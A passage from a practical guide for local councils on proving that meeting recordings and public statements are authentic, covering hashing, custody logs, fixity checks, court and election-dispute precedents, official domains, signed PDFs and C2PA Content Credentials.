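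Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so 720 segments need ten levels. The reporter can therefore check a 6.25-megabyte segment with at most ten extra hashes of 32 bytes each, or 320 bytes, and doesn't need the full 4.5 gigabytes. If the council has to remove a resident's medical details from one segment, it can withhold that segment and publish its hash, and the public can still check the other 719.

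For one meeting, a tree saves little over a plain list of hashes. All 720 hashes fit in about 23 kilobytes, and a council could put the list on its website and publish the list's hash. A tree is more useful when one root covers many meetings. Two such meetings a month for a year produce 17,280 segments. Checking any one of them against the root takes only 15 hashes (480 bytes), while the full list would be 553 kilobytes.

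In either case, the recorder has to write the segments as separate files, or the software has to split the recording without recompressing it. A clip that a resident downloads from a video platform will not match any segment.

### Why a re-encoded copy fails

An access copy on a video platform never matches the master file's hash, because the platform compresses uploads, which changes the data in every frame. A mismatch therefore can't show whether the copy was forged or only compressed.

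A council can reduce the problem by offering an exact copy of the master file, or its segments, for download from its website beside the streaming version. But video formats become obsolete, and an archive that wants people to be able to watch a meeting in thirty years will have to convert the file. The original hash will then match only the old version. The archive can keep both versions, or log the conversion and hash the new file, but in the second case people have to trust the log.

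### ARCHANGEL: hashing the picture and sound

Researchers at the University of Surrey, the Open Data Institute and the British National Archives tried to solve this with a hash that would still match after a file was converted but change if someone edited the content. Collomosse, Bui and colleagues (2018) had already proposed storing hashes of public documents on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of. Bui, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *ARCHANGEL*, extended the idea to video and ran a trial with the national archives of the United Kingdom, Estonia and Norway.

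The system trains a small neural network separately for each video, or for each group of similar scenes in it. The network learns to turn each block of about 30 seconds into a short code, with separate codes for picture and sound. Training also includes copies of the video compressed in 50 different ways, so that the network learns to give them nearly the same codes as the original. For each block, the system sets a threshold equal to the largest distance between the original's code and the code of any compressed copy. When someone later submits a copy for checking, the system treats a block as altered if its code is further from the original's than the threshold. This also shows roughly where in the video the change is.

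The tests included seven court hearings from the National Archives, the closest material in the study to a council meeting. They ran from 4 minutes to 2 hours. The researchers made 10 harmless copies of each video in a newer format, 100 copies with 1 to 10 seconds missing, and 100 with white noise replacing 1 to 10 seconds of the picture or sound.

| Videos | Share of altered copies that the system caught (recall) | Share of its alarms that were correct (precision) |
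|---|---|---|
| 7 court hearings | 92.5% | 91.9% |
| 5 Olympic videos from YouTube | 82.3% | 94.4% |
| 21 broadcasts of the 1992 Olympics | 75.6% | 98.1% |

Sound did much of the work in the court hearings, because the picture barely changes. That is probably true of most council meetings too.

These results are good by research standards but too weak to rely on as evidence. If the court figures assume equal numbers of altered and harmless copies, the system wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, an archive that converted 1,000 recordings, one of them edited, would get about 80 false alarms and would probably catch the real edit. A person would have to check every flagged recording.

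The system was also unreliable on edits shorter than two seconds. Cutting the "not" from "I do not support this application" in a council recording removes only a fraction of a second. The researchers tested only cuts and white noise, so their results don't show whether the system would detect a cloned voice or a swapped face. They also acknowledge that they trusted each video at the moment it entered the archive, so ARCHANGEL, like a SHA-256 hash computed late, can't reveal earlier changes.

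Training took several hours per video on specialised machines, and the archive had to keep a network of 100 to 200 megabytes for each clip because nobody could check the video without it.

ARCHANGEL was a two-year project whose results date from 2019, before convincing voice cloning became cheap. Official advice has since leaned towards other methods. In a draft published in August 2026, FADGI suggests that archives consider signed provenance data such as Content Credentials, or expand the preservation records they already keep for each file. It is sensible for a council to keep the original file and its exact hash, and to use content-based comparison, if at all, only to find passages that a person should watch.

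### Where to publish the hash

A timestamp is strong evidence, but it takes software to check and few residents have heard of it. Publishing the hash, which is 64 characters and fits on one line, gives copies of it to people the council doesn't control. If an insider then replaces both the recording and the stored hash, the new hash won't match the published copies.

| Where | Cost and delay | Who could change it later | Main weakness |
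|---|---|---|---|
| Next meeting's minutes | Nothing, but often two weeks or more | An insider with access to the minutes, until others have copies | The same office holds the recording and the minutes |
| Newspaper notice | The price of a short notice, and a few days | Practically nobody, once libraries have the paper | A misprinted character, or no local paper |
| Public log that only accepts additions | Low, and within minutes | The log's operator, though outsiders who keep checking it would notice | Somebody has to keep checking |
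| Public blockchain | A transaction fee and some expertise, within minutes or hours | Nobody, unless they control most of the network | Residents can't easily read it, and need proof that the entry is the council's |

The public log uses the tree described above. The operator publishes a new root whenever it adds entries, and anyone who saved an earlier root can ask for a short proof that the log still contains everything it did then. If nobody monitors the log, it gives little more protection than the council's own website.

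The case for a blockchain is that it removes the need to trust any single institution. Bui and colleagues argued that people once accepted an archive's word but increasingly question institutions, and they wanted people to be able to rely partly on the technology instead. Their ledger was open only to approved members. Each archive ran a computer that confirmed new entries, and rewriting the history would have taken a majority. They thought the archives of independent nations were unlikely to agree to that. This is reasonable for a large group, but in a group of three, two members could do it. During the trial, the network also had four extra confirming computers for testing and control, which outnumbered the archives' three, so the trial did not really test that safeguard.

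A blockchain offers a town council little that paper doesn't. As with a blockchain, no single institution can rewrite a hash printed in a newspaper that several libraries keep, and a judge or a resident can understand the printed version without an expert.

The cheapest measure, which the table omits because it is hardly publication, is for the clerk to email the hash to every councillor, including the opposition, and to a local reporter on the night of the meeting. To hide a later change to the recording, an insider would then have to alter emails in the inboxes of people with a motive to expose the change. I would combine that email with a timestamp the same evening and a line in the next minutes, and add a newspaper notice if the meeting is likely to lead to a court case.

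## Keep a custody record that survives a challenge

A hash mismatch shows that a recording has changed, but not who changed it or whether they had a good reason. To establish that, a council needs a chain of custody, the documented history of who held the file, when, and what they did to it. *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026), a paper for libraries, archives and museums, traces this archival principle back to at least the nineteenth century.

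The log has to make sense to someone who wasn't there and doesn't trust the council. The example below follows an invented meeting from the chamber to the archives. It shows only the first four characters of each hash, but a real log needs all 64. The name in brackets is the person who wrote the entry.

| Time | Who acted (who logged it) | Action | Hash before | Hash after | Where the file is | Reason |
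|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Oct, 21:40 | Reyes, clerk (Okafor) | Stopped the recorder | – | – | Recorder in the chamber | Meeting closed |
| 6 Oct, 21:46 | Reyes (Okafor) | Exported the master file without converting it | – | 4f9c | Clerk's server | To create the master file |
| 6 Oct, 21:51 | Reyes (Okafor) | Got a trusted timestamp and emailed the hash to all councillors | 4f9c | 4f9c | Clerk's server | To fix the date |
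| 6 Oct, 22:05 | Okafor, IT (Reyes) | Copied the master file | 4f9c | 4f9c | County server, another building | Second copy |
| 7 Oct, 09:20 | Chen, communications (Reyes) | Made a captioned access copy and uploaded it | 4f9c | b07d | Video host | Publication |
| 9 Oct, 14:10 | Chen (Reyes) | Muted eight seconds of the access copy, from 1:12:30, and replaced the upload | b07d | 91ce | Video host | A resident named a relative's illness; city attorney approved |
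| 6 Nov, 02:00 | Scheduled software (automatic) | Fixity check on both master copies | 4f9c | 4f9c | Clerk's and county servers | Monthly check |
| 4 Dec, 10:15 | Doyle, archivist (Reyes) | Copied the master file to tape and read it back | 4f9c | 4f9c | County archives, tape 0417 | Third copy |

Someone who notices eight silent seconds in the online video can find out who muted them and why from this log. The November check shows that the master file still has the missing words.

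Some facts apply to the recording as a whole and belong in a header above the table. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Archiving Digital and Multimedia Evidence*, from an American working group that writes guidance for forensic laboratories, recommends recording the file's original source, the legal authority for keeping it, its format, the software needed to open it and the hash method. It also recommends recording how files relate to each other, such as which was converted from which, and who has retrieved each file and why. NIST's evidence management guidance includes an example custody form that a clerk could adapt.

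### Separate the person who edits from the person who logs

A log in an ordinary spreadsheet is as easy to alter as the recording. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022), written for police evidence managers, identifies four weak points in digital custody. Someone can change a file before anyone hashes it, change it later and overwrite the stored hash, or exploit an outdated hash method to make two versions with the same hash. Files or hashes can also change by accident.

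Hashing a file promptly with SHA-256 guards against edits made before hashing and against outdated hashing methods. Someone with the right permissions could still overwrite the hash, so Guttman and colleagues want it recorded where people with access to the evidence cannot alter it. They accept something as simple as an email. LOCKSS, a library preservation programme that keeps many copies, is stricter and would give no single person or system privileged access to both the files and their hashes.

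If one IT administrator has full control of every server, as is common, the recordings can stay with that administrator, but the custody log should be kept on a system run by someone else, such as the county archivist. In a town with one clerk and no IT staff, the clerk can email each log entry to the auditor the same day.

Guttman and colleagues also suggest hash chains, which work well for logs. The software adds to each entry the hash of the entry before it. If someone later rewrites the entry for 7 October, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in the next entry. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry too. If the clerk emails the newest hash to an outsider each month, comparing the log with the emailed hashes would expose even a complete rewrite.

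### Decide who may delete

The National Digital Stewardship Alliance (NDSA), an American network of preservation institutions, publishes a widely used checklist called *Levels of Digital Preservation*. The 2019 version sets out four levels of control over files. At the first level, an institution decides which people and software may read, write, move and delete files. At the second, it documents and applies those permissions. At the third, it keeps logs that identify who did what, and at the fourth, it reviews those logs periodically. A later version, which NDSA's page for the checklist dates to March 2026, focuses on environmental sustainability.

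A council might let the technician who runs the recorder add new files but not change or delete existing ones. Communications staff could read the master file and make access copies. Deleting a master file could require two people, a records officer to confirm that the retention period has ended and that no complaint or lawsuit requires the file, and the clerk to delete it. The log entry should remain after the recording is deleted so that the council can later show it deleted the file on schedule.

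Both authorized people and recording software can delete files, and many systems do so automatically after a set number of days. If a clerk notes in the log that deletion is suspended but doesn't turn it off in the settings, the file will still be deleted.

### Keep a second copy outside the video host

SWGDE advises keeping three copies, ideally on different kinds of media and in different places, and never fewer than two. Mirrored disks in one server don't count as a second copy. The version on a council's video channel doesn't count either, because it will not match the published hash.

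Four years of meetings fit on a portable drive, but a drive left in a drawer is a poor archive. Guttman and colleagues estimate, with very high confidence, that an unpowered device will stay readable for under a year if it is a solid-state drive, under two years if it is a hard disk, and 20 years if it is tape. These figures are deliberately cautious, and most devices last longer. The guidance is inconsistent, because elsewhere it accepts hard disks for long-term storage if someone recopies them every 20 years. A small council that can't afford a tape drive can still use hard disks safely if it plugs them in and checks them every few months.

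### How often to run fixity checks

At a minimum, SWGDE recommends checking a file whenever the organisation receives it, retrieves it, or moves it between devices or systems. It also recommends a check after anything that could have damaged the storage, such as a power failure, a disk replacement or a burst pipe. Regular checks are optional, depending on how long the organisation keeps the file and how reliable the storage is. *In Depth*, guidance from the Orbis Cascade library consortium, recommends regular checks, for example monthly.

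In a survey that NDSA (2026) published in April, 94 per cent of the 89 organisations that gave usable responses used fixity information, but they varied widely in how often they checked it. A quarter had never had a fixity error. Among the rest, the usual causes were corrupted data and interrupted network transfers. So a failed check is more likely to be an accident than an attack, though the respondents cared enough about preservation to answer a survey about it, and few of them would have insiders with a political motive to edit a file.

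For a council, monthly checks are a reasonable default. A computer that reads 100 megabytes a second can check all 650 gigabytes of a four-year archive in under two hours. Monthly checks also limit how far back an investigator has to look. If a file passed on 6 November and failed on 6 December, it changed between those dates, and the server's access log should show who was connected. This works only if the server keeps its access log for longer than the interval between checks. If a council checks once a year and its server deletes access logs after 90 days, the log from when a file changed will often be gone by the time the council discovers the change.

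Copies held by an outside storage provider are harder to check. SWGDE warns that hosted providers usually offer no way to check files without downloading them, and archival cloud storage often charges for downloads. It suggests that an organisation could check only its local copy, after confirming that it wrote the remote one correctly. But an untested remote copy may be unusable when the council needs it. Checking a sample of the remote files once a year would be a fair compromise.

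When a check fails, the clerk should not immediately restore the backup. LOCKSS points out that repairs are themselves dangerous, because a bad copy can overwrite a good one. A safer order is:

1. Set the failing file aside, unchanged.
2. Run the check again on another computer.
3. Compare every other copy with the hash that the council published, and not only with the one in its own system.
4. If the council hashed the recording in segments, find the segment that changed and watch it.
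5. Read the access log for the period since the last successful check.
6. Restore from a copy that matches the published hash, and log all of this.

If no copy matches, Guttman and colleagues advise examining the custody and security of the surviving file to judge whether the change was deliberate. FADGI's draft guidance suggests altering a test file on purpose to see whether the system detects the change.

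### What to require of vendors

Most councils record, store or stream their meetings on another organisation's system. The 2024 draft of SWGDE's *Best Practices for Maintaining the Integrity of Imagery* notes that an organisation that sends files to a third party gives up control of their integrity. It calls for a contract before any transfer, and for a way to show, without relying on the vendor, who accessed the files and that they are intact. It also advises against verifying files with proprietary software, since the vendor may no longer exist when a dispute arises.

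In practice, the contract should require the vendor to:

- supply the original file, byte for byte, and not a recompressed version
- export the access and deletion logs in an open format, and keep them as long as the recording
- give written notice before it deletes anything or changes its retention settings
- provide a named employee who can certify or testify to how the system keeps its logs
- return everything if the contract ends or the company fails, for a fee agreed at the start

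Guttman and colleagues warn that a storage contract may end before the retention period does, and that providers charge for retrieving archived data. If the provider encrypts the files, the council needs its own copy of the keys.

A council should test the export before signing, and once a year afterwards. FADGI also recommends deciding in advance which version of the custody information prevails if, say, the vendor's database and the council's log give different dates. Usually the council's log should prevail, because council staff can explain it to a judge.

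### How American courts treat gaps

American courts don't expect custody logs to be perfect. Before a jury sees an item, the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that it is what the proponent says it is. A missing signature or a weekend the log doesn't account for usually won't keep the item out of evidence. The opponent can point out the gap, and the jury decides how far to trust the item.

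In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), a case about laboratory certificates in a drug trial, the US Supreme Court quoted with approval an appeals court's statement that gaps in the chain of custody "normally go to the weight of the evidence rather than its admissibility". It added that prosecutors need not call everyone who handled the item.

Gaps in custody most often make evidence inadmissible when the item looks like others of its kind, as powders do. In *Graham v. State* (1970), the Indiana Supreme Court reversed a heroin conviction because the state could not account for the package for several days. But a missing witness may not matter, even with drugs. In *United States v. Howard-Arias* (1982), a federal appeals court upheld the use of marijuana from a sinking boat although one officer in the chain had not testified, because the chain only had to be complete enough to make a swap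 or tampering improbable.

A meeting recording is much easier to identify than a bag of powder, because the clerk can watch it and confirm that it shows the meeting she attended. A gap in the custody record could still prevent authentication if the file turned up on an unlabelled drive with no log or hash, and nobody who attended could vouch for it.

A recording can still be challenged after a court admits it. A judge would probably accept the clerk's testimony and admit the recording that a technician shortened on Wednesday and the clerk hashed on Thursday. But a resident who remembers the missing forty seconds could then ask who had the file for those two days, and the council couldn't answer if the log has no entry for Wednesday.

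### Kenya, 2017: the missing forms and the closed servers

Election courts have been much stricter with custodians than this. They have to decide whether the public can rely on a whole result, and a gap in the custody record can be enough to overturn it. The election cases that follow involved paper forms, server logs, passwords and correction fluid, not AI.

Kenya voted on 8 August 2017 at 40,883 polling stations. Officials at each station wrote the presidential result on a Form 34A, and constituency officers added these up on Forms 34B. The law required the stations' results to go electronically to the constituency and national centres. On 11 August the chair of the electoral commission declared that Uhuru Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by 8,203,290 votes to 6,762,224. Odinga challenged the result, alleging among other things that outsiders had gained access to the commission's system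 and manipulated the figures.

In *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017*, a majority of the Supreme Court of Kenya annulled the presidential election because it was neither transparent nor verifiable, though they had seen no evidence against the voting or the counting at polling stations. Custody of the results had broken down between the stations and the national centre. The majority found that the electoral commission's chair had declared the result before the commission had all the Forms 34A, relying only on Forms 34B, some of them "of dubious authenticity". They held that the size of Kenyatta's vote was irrelevant. According to Kenya Law's summary, the court ordered a new election within 60 days.

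The commission hurt its case most by disobeying a court order about its servers. As Mwakilishi reported at the time, the judges found that it had not given the petitioners the access they were due to the server users' login trails. hbriefs' *Raila Amolo Odinga ors v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission ors* quotes their reasoning that, because the commission had custody of the records, the burden shifted to it to prove that it had followed the law. The logs "would have proved or disproved" the hacking claim. Without them, the court never established that anyone had hacked the system, and the commission lost its chance to disprove the claim.

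Kenyatta won the repeat election, which Odinga boycotted. (A petition against the 2022 result, which also turned on forms and server logs, ended very differently.)

### Malawi, 2020: correction fluid on the tally sheets

In Malawi's presidential election of May 2019, the electoral commission declared Arthur Peter Mutharika the winner with 1,940,709 votes. Lazarus Chakwera had 1,781,740 and Saulos Chilima 1,018,369. Chakwera and Chilima challenged the result in court, and the Constitutional Court annulled it in February 2020.

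The custody failure in Malawi's 2019 election was in how officials corrected figures. AfricanLII's *Inescapable conclusion Malawi polls fatally flawed say ConCourt judges* (2020) reports that the judges found polling officials and other commission staff had altered tally sheets by writing over figures or covering them with correction fluid. The judges did not find that bribery had been proved, or that there was conclusive evidence that officials had told people how to vote. Mmegi's *Reflections on Malawi's 2019 elections court decisions*, an opinion article, adds that only about a quarter of the result sheets had been verified. It says the correction fluid was used on ballot papers, but the court's finding concerned tally sheets.

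Some of those corrections may have been honest, since officials make arithmetic mistakes at the end of a long count. But correction fluid hides the old figure, so nobody could tell an honest correction from a fraudulent one. For the same reason, nobody should ever erase an entry in a custody log, on paper or on screen. Whoever finds a mistake should add a new entry that gives the old value, the right value, the reason and their name.

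Malawi's highest court, the Supreme Court of Appeal, upheld the annulment in May 2020 (*MSCA Constitutional Appeal No. 1 of 2020*). MalawiLII's summary of the judgment also lists duplicate, fake and unsigned sheets. The commission argued that the petitioners had not shown a different winner, but the judges held that they could not uphold a result from a largely flawed process, whether or not anyone could say how many votes the flaws had changed. Chakwera won the new election that June.

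The judgment also quotes an earlier Malawian case in which a fire destroyed ballot boxes after a parliamentary election, while the commission had a legal duty to keep them secure for twelve months. The commission argued that the losing candidate had not proved that irregularities affected the result. The court answered that he had never been able to see the boxes, and that the commission had to show the fire was not its fault and had not done so. It upheld a fresh election. If a council loses a recording during its retention period, its residents, at least, could likewise expect it to show that the loss was not its fault.

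### Mesa County, 2021: the custodian as the insider

In Mesa County, Colorado, the official responsible for custody breached it herself. In May 2021 Tina Peters, the county clerk who ran elections there, let an unauthorised man use someone else's name to attend a software update of the voting system. He copied the system's hard drives, and the data and some of the passwords appeared online that summer.

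Colorado's secretary of state barred the county from using the equipment again because nobody could vouch any longer for who had accessed it. Peters's supporters said the copied data showed vote-rigging, but the district attorney's office investigated and found no evidence of it. A jury convicted Peters in August 2024 on seven of ten counts.

The equipment became unusable even though no one had shown that any vote had changed. Most rules on access would not have prevented this, because the clerk granted the access. A control on the clerk has to come from outside the office: a second person who must be present, an access log on somebody else's system, or cameras that the clerk can't switch off.

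### Venezuela, 2024: copies in the hands of rivals

Venezuela shows what people can do when the custodian will not open its records. After the presidential election of 28 July 2024, the electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro re-elected with just over half the vote but did not publish the results from each voting machine. The machines print tally sheets when the polls close, and party witnesses can keep copies. Opposition witnesses gathered copies from more than 80 per cent of the machines and put them online. On these sheets, their candidate, Edmundo González, had about 67 per cent of the vote and Maduro had about 30 per cent.

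Even incomplete copies could test the official result. If they covered exactly 80 per cent of the votes and Maduro won every vote in the missing 20 per cent, González would still have led by about 54 per cent to 44. The opposition had as much interest in the result as the government and could have forged the copies, but the sheets carried printed security codes, and a panel of United Nations experts that examined a small sample found all the features of the genuine documents. The Carter Center, an American organisation that had observed the election, said it could not verify the announced result and that the election could not be considered democratic.

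None of this changed who governed. Venezuela's supreme court endorsed the official result in August, González left for Spain in September, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025. The copies gave outsiders good reason to reject the announced result, but could not force any Venezuelan institution to act.

Emailing the hash to opposition councillors makes a later change to the recording detectable, but a hash can't restore a lost file. The council could also give the master file to people who would not cooperate in a lie, such as the leader of the opposition group, a local reporter and the public library. If the council's copy and a rival's copy then differ, the published hash shows which one matches the original. Copies held only by political allies protect against a failed disk, but not against the allies all wanting the recording to disappear.

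The copies should leave out closed sessions and any passage the council has lawfully redacted. For this material, the council has only its own log and the copies at the archives, so it needs the strictest separation between the people who can edit the file and the people who keep the log.

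## Sign and publish official recordings and statements

A well-kept master file helps residents only if they can find it and can tell that the copy in front of them came from the council. Most residents will check the web address, crest or account name and will never compute a hash, so a council should make its web address and accounts reliable before it spends money on signatures.

### Start with the web address

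In the United States, only government bodies can register a web address ending in .gov. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, checks each applicant, charges nothing, and publishes a list of registered addresses. A forger who copies a city's website has to host the copy at a different address, such as a similar-looking .com. Most of the country's roughly 90,000 local governments, many of them small water or fire districts, still don't have a .gov address. A 2023 California law gives cities and counties until January 2029 to move their websites to .gov or .ca.gov. British councils get the same protection from .gov.uk.

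An official domain protects web pages better than email, because a sender can fake the "from" line. Whoever invited the mayors of Budapest and Madrid to the Klitschko calls did this. After one phishing attempt, MDEQ, Mississippi's environmental regulator, told the public that its genuine emails all come from addresses ending in @mdeq.ms.gov. This rule is good, but only safe if the agency also uses DMARC, a setting that tells other mail servers to reject messages that falsely use its domain.

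Social media platforms control account names and badges, so a council should list its official accounts on its own website, including closed ones, and link each account back to the list. One account impersonated Mississippi's wildlife agency and announced that hunters could use bait and feeders on all public hunting land in the 2025–26 season. The agency replied that it releases rules only through its website and verified accounts, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *Wildlife officials urge public to ignore fake social media post*. The impostor could have posted the same statement, but hunters can tell the two accounts apart by checking a list on a government domain.

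Each public statement also needs a permanent page on the council's register, with a reference number, the date, the full text and the signed file. The council should add corrections below the original text and keep the page when the mayor or the website changes. If the register is complete, the council can answer a forgery like York's flag statement with "we number everything we publish, and this isn't there", which is stronger than "we have no record of it". But a single missing press release undermines that answer, because people can then argue that the forged statement was also left off by mistake. The safest practice is to publish on the register first and post only links elsewhere.

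### The Mississippi advisory

In early December 2026, a false advisory in the name of Mississippi governor Tate Reeves spread on social media. It announced statewide restrictions from 1 January 2027 on trail rides, horseback gatherings, bonfires and other large outdoor events. SuperTalk Mississippi's *Mississippi DPS warns of AI-generated fake public safety advisory* (2026) reported that the state's Department of Public Safety had publicly disowned the advisory.

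Bureau of AI's *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, gives the fullest account of the department's warning and quotes the local television station WAPT. The fake advisory carried state seals, agency identifiers, a fabricated signature and a QR code. The department said the advisory had no legal authority. It asked people not to share it or scan the code, and to check announcements through official state channels. Nobody has reported who made the advisory or with which tool.

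Forgers were copying marks like these before generative AI. In September 2020, a letter with Reeves's portrait, the state seal and his forged signature announced the end of the state's mask rules. It contained errors such as "on or in they establishments", and the governor's spokeswoman called it "absolutely fake", the Mississippi Free Press reported. Forgers can now use language models to avoid such mistakes, so readers can no longer rely on the clue that probably gave the 2020 letter away.

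In 2020, officials could send people to the Secretary of State's page of executive orders, where anyone could see that no such order existed. It is harder to show that an advisory doesn't exist, because agencies issue advisories in many forms and places. A register only helps people check the kinds of document it covers.

The QR code is the most dangerous of the marks because it looks like a way to check a notice. It only encodes a web address, and a forger can make it lead to a page that "confirms" the notice or asks for money. Mississippi Free Press' *Text scam targets Mississippians with fake MDPS traffic violation collection notices* describes a message with the state logo that posed as a county court notice and asked people to scan a code to pay. On its genuine notices, a council should print the reference number and web address as text so that people can type the address themselves.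 It can add a QR code as a convenience.

### Sign minutes and notices as PDFs

A council can sign documents with ordinary PDF software and a certificate bought in its own name. The software signs the whole file except for the space reserved for the signature and certificate. When a resident opens the file, her PDF reader checks both and warns her if someone has altered a figure in the minutes.

The US Government Publishing Office, which publishes federal laws and the Congressional Record on its govinfo website, signs its PDFs this way. It also prints an eagle seal on the first page, but a careful reader checks the signature panel to verify the file.

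The best legal model is the 2011 Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act, which a number of American states have adopted. It applies when a state makes the online version of its statutes or similar legal material official. The publisher must give users a way to check whether their copy still matches the official one, and must preserve the material and keep it permanently available. The act does not require a particular technology, so a signature or a public list of hashes would satisfy it. It does not cover a town's minutes, but a town could apply the same test by making sure that a resident who downloaded the minutes two years ago can check them today without phoning the clerk.

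Some practical points decide whether that works:

- The clerk should sign minutes only after the council approves them. A signed draft will look official forever.
- The council should buy from an issuer that common PDF readers accept. Otherwise they report that the signature's validity is unknown, which a resident may take as a sign of forgery.
- The file should include a trusted timestamp and proof that the certificate was valid on the day, so that the signature still checks after the certificate expires.
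- A scan of the clerk's handwritten signature is not a digital signature, and publishing one gives forgers something to paste.

A screenshot or a printout loses the signature. The answer to "is this picture of your minutes real?" is therefore always the permanent page.

### What Content Credentials put in a file

Content Credentials cover video, which PDF signatures don't, as well as images, audio and many document formats. They are signed data about where a file came from, in a format set by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The current specification is version 2.4, from April 2026. C2PA (2026) described the mechanism and its seven parts in detail in version 2.3, released that January.

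1. **Assertions.** The recording or editing software writes a set of statements about the file: which device made it, when, what someone did to it, often a small still image. Some come from a person and others from the machine.
2. **The binding.** One of the assertions has to contain a hash of the file, which ties the credentials to this file and no other. The hash leaves out the bytes that hold the credentials themselves, because a file can't contain its own hash. The software can leave out other parts too.
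3. **The claim.** The software lists all the assertions in one short document, with a hash of each.
4. **The signature.** It signs the claim with a private key.
5. **The certificate.** It attaches a certificate that names the holder of the key. C2PA (2025) preferred existing standards to new ones, so this is the same kind of certificate that websites use.
6. **The timestamp.** An outside authority can sign the date, so that a checking tool can later confirm that the certificate was valid at the time. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, showed that someone can replace this timestamp undetected, so a council should keep its own separate timestamp from the night of the meeting.
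7. **The source files.** When an editor makes a new file from an old one, the software adds an assertion that refers to the old file and copies the old credentials into the new file.

If a forger changes the picture, it no longer matches the hash in the binding. If he corrects the binding, it no longer matches the hash in the claim, and if he corrects the claim, the signature is no longer valid. He can sign the new claim with his own key, but the certificate for that key won't name the council or its software.

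Signing a statement does not show that it is true. Under C2PA's principles, its specifications should not judge whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", only whether the data belongs to the file, is correctly formed and has not changed.

### What "trusted" means

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists three results that a checking tool can give. "Valid" means the credentials are intact and match the file, though the signer may not be on C2PA's trust list. "Trusted" means the signer is also on that list. "No Content Credentials found" means the file never had credentials or has lost them. A fourth result, invalid, occurs when the file or the credentials have changed.

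Since version 2.0, in January 2024, the default trust list has covered issuers that certify hardware and software, not people or organisations. "Trusted" therefore means that a recognised product signed the file, though a resident could easily take it to mean that the file came from the council. If a vendor's editing program signs everything its customers export with the vendor's certificate, the council's clip and a forger's clip from the same program would both show as trusted, with the same signer's name.

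The software can add an identity assertion to put the council's name in the credentials. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* defines this as a way for someone to prove control of a digital identity and bind it to a signed file. This is arguably the most important part of the system for a public body, because residents rarely want to know which program made a file.

### One clip, from master file to captioned copy

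The invented meeting of 6 October shows how the parts work together. At 21:46 Reyes, the clerk, exported the master file, whose hash begins 4f9c. If she now embeds credentials in it, the file changes and so does the hash. C2PA allows for this by letting software keep credentials in a separate file when it would be wrong to modify the original. Reyes therefore stores the master's credentials beside it, and 4f9c stays correct. (A recorder that signs as it records avoids the problem, because the credentials are already inside when she first computes the hash.)

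The next morning Chen, in communications, opens the master in editing software that supports credentials, adds captions, and exports the access copy. Two days later she mutes the eight seconds about a relative's illness. Suppose the software's certificate is on the trust list. A checking tool would then report roughly this:

| File | What the credentials contain | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Master file alone | Nothing, because they are in the separate file | No Content Credentials found |
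| Master file with its separate credentials | Creation on 6 October, and the file's hash | Trusted |
| Captioned access copy | The captioning, a new hash, and the master's credentials | Trusted, with two steps in the history |
| Access copy with eight seconds muted | The muting, a new hash, and both earlier sets | Trusted, with three steps |
| Muted copy after a forger dubs in a sentence | Unchanged | Invalid, because the file doesn't match its hash |
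| Same forgery with the credentials removed | Nothing | No Content Credentials found |
| Same forgery, signed with a certificate the forger made | The forger's own statements | Valid but not trusted |

A credential check gives the same result for a council's unsigned original recording as for an unsigned forgery. Nearly every clip of a council meeting, genuine or not, currently lacks credentials, so C2PA's advice to treat such files cautiously becomes useful only once a council signs everything it publishes.

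The history in the captioned copy is also weaker evidence than it looks. The tool can check the captioned copy against its own hash, but it can't check the master's hash without the master. The link between the two is therefore a signed statement by Chen's software that she started from the master. If anyone doubts it, the council has to produce the master and let them watch both and compare them. The credentials can show that Chen muted something, but the reason and the city attorney's approval are in the custody log, so the published page should quote the log entry.

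This works only if every program in the chain supports credentials. If Chen captions the video in one that doesn't, the access copy will carry no record of the earlier steps. C2PA suggests asking vendors to demonstrate the product in the buyer's real workflow, with credentials applied automatically rather than through a setting that staff must remember to turn on.

### Redacting the credentials themselves

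In C2PA, redaction means removing an assertion, such as the recorder's location, from an earlier set of credentials. Records officers use the word for what Chen did to the eight seconds. The software deletes the assertion or overwrites it with zeros, and must list the removal in the new claim so that anyone can see what kind of information was removed, but not its contents. The software is not allowed to remove the history of edits or the hash that binds the credentials to the file.

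Clerks need to know that credentials can reveal what an edit removed. If the council blurs a child's face in the access copy, that copy also contains the master's credentials, and the still image in them may show the face. Someone has to remove that image too before publication.

When the video stays the same, the software can add an "update" to the existing credentials. A council could use one to add a timestamp it couldn't get on the night because the connection was down.

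### Live meetings

A live stream has no finished file to hash, so version 2.3 introduced two ways to sign a stream as it is broadcast. In the first, every segment carries a full set of credentials. In the second, the stream opens with one set that contains the public half of a temporary key, and the software uses the private half to sign a short record in each segment. Haller explains in a demonstration of the second method that the viewer's player receives the streamer's identity at the start and can then check each segment as it arrives. For a two-hour meeting in ten-second segments, the second method uses the main key once instead of 720 times, which makes that key easier to keep safe.

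Signing the stream would reveal when someone rebroadcasts a meeting with altered sound, if the audience's player checks the signature. Like a hash, a signature would not protect against an impostor who joins the meeting by video link.

Version 2.3 also lets software embed credentials in plain text as invisible characters. A mayor's written statement could then keep its signature when copied and pasted. This would not have helped with the fake York statement, which was an image.

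### Durable credentials

Re-exporting a video or taking a screenshot often removes the credentials. C2PA's durable credentials let a checking tool recover them using a watermark or a fingerprint. The publisher can hide a watermark in the picture or sound, too faint for people to notice, that stores a short reference. Software can instead compute a fingerprint from the content, much as a music app identifies a song from a few seconds of audio. The publisher keeps a copy of the credentials in a searchable database, and the tool reads the watermark or computes the fingerprint to look them up.

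The watermark survives a screenshot or a re-recording, but it holds very little data, and C2PA acknowledges that people can sometimes remove or fake one. A fingerprint needs nothing hidden in the file, but it gives only a probable match, as with ARCHANGEL. Under the specification, neither may replace the exact hash.

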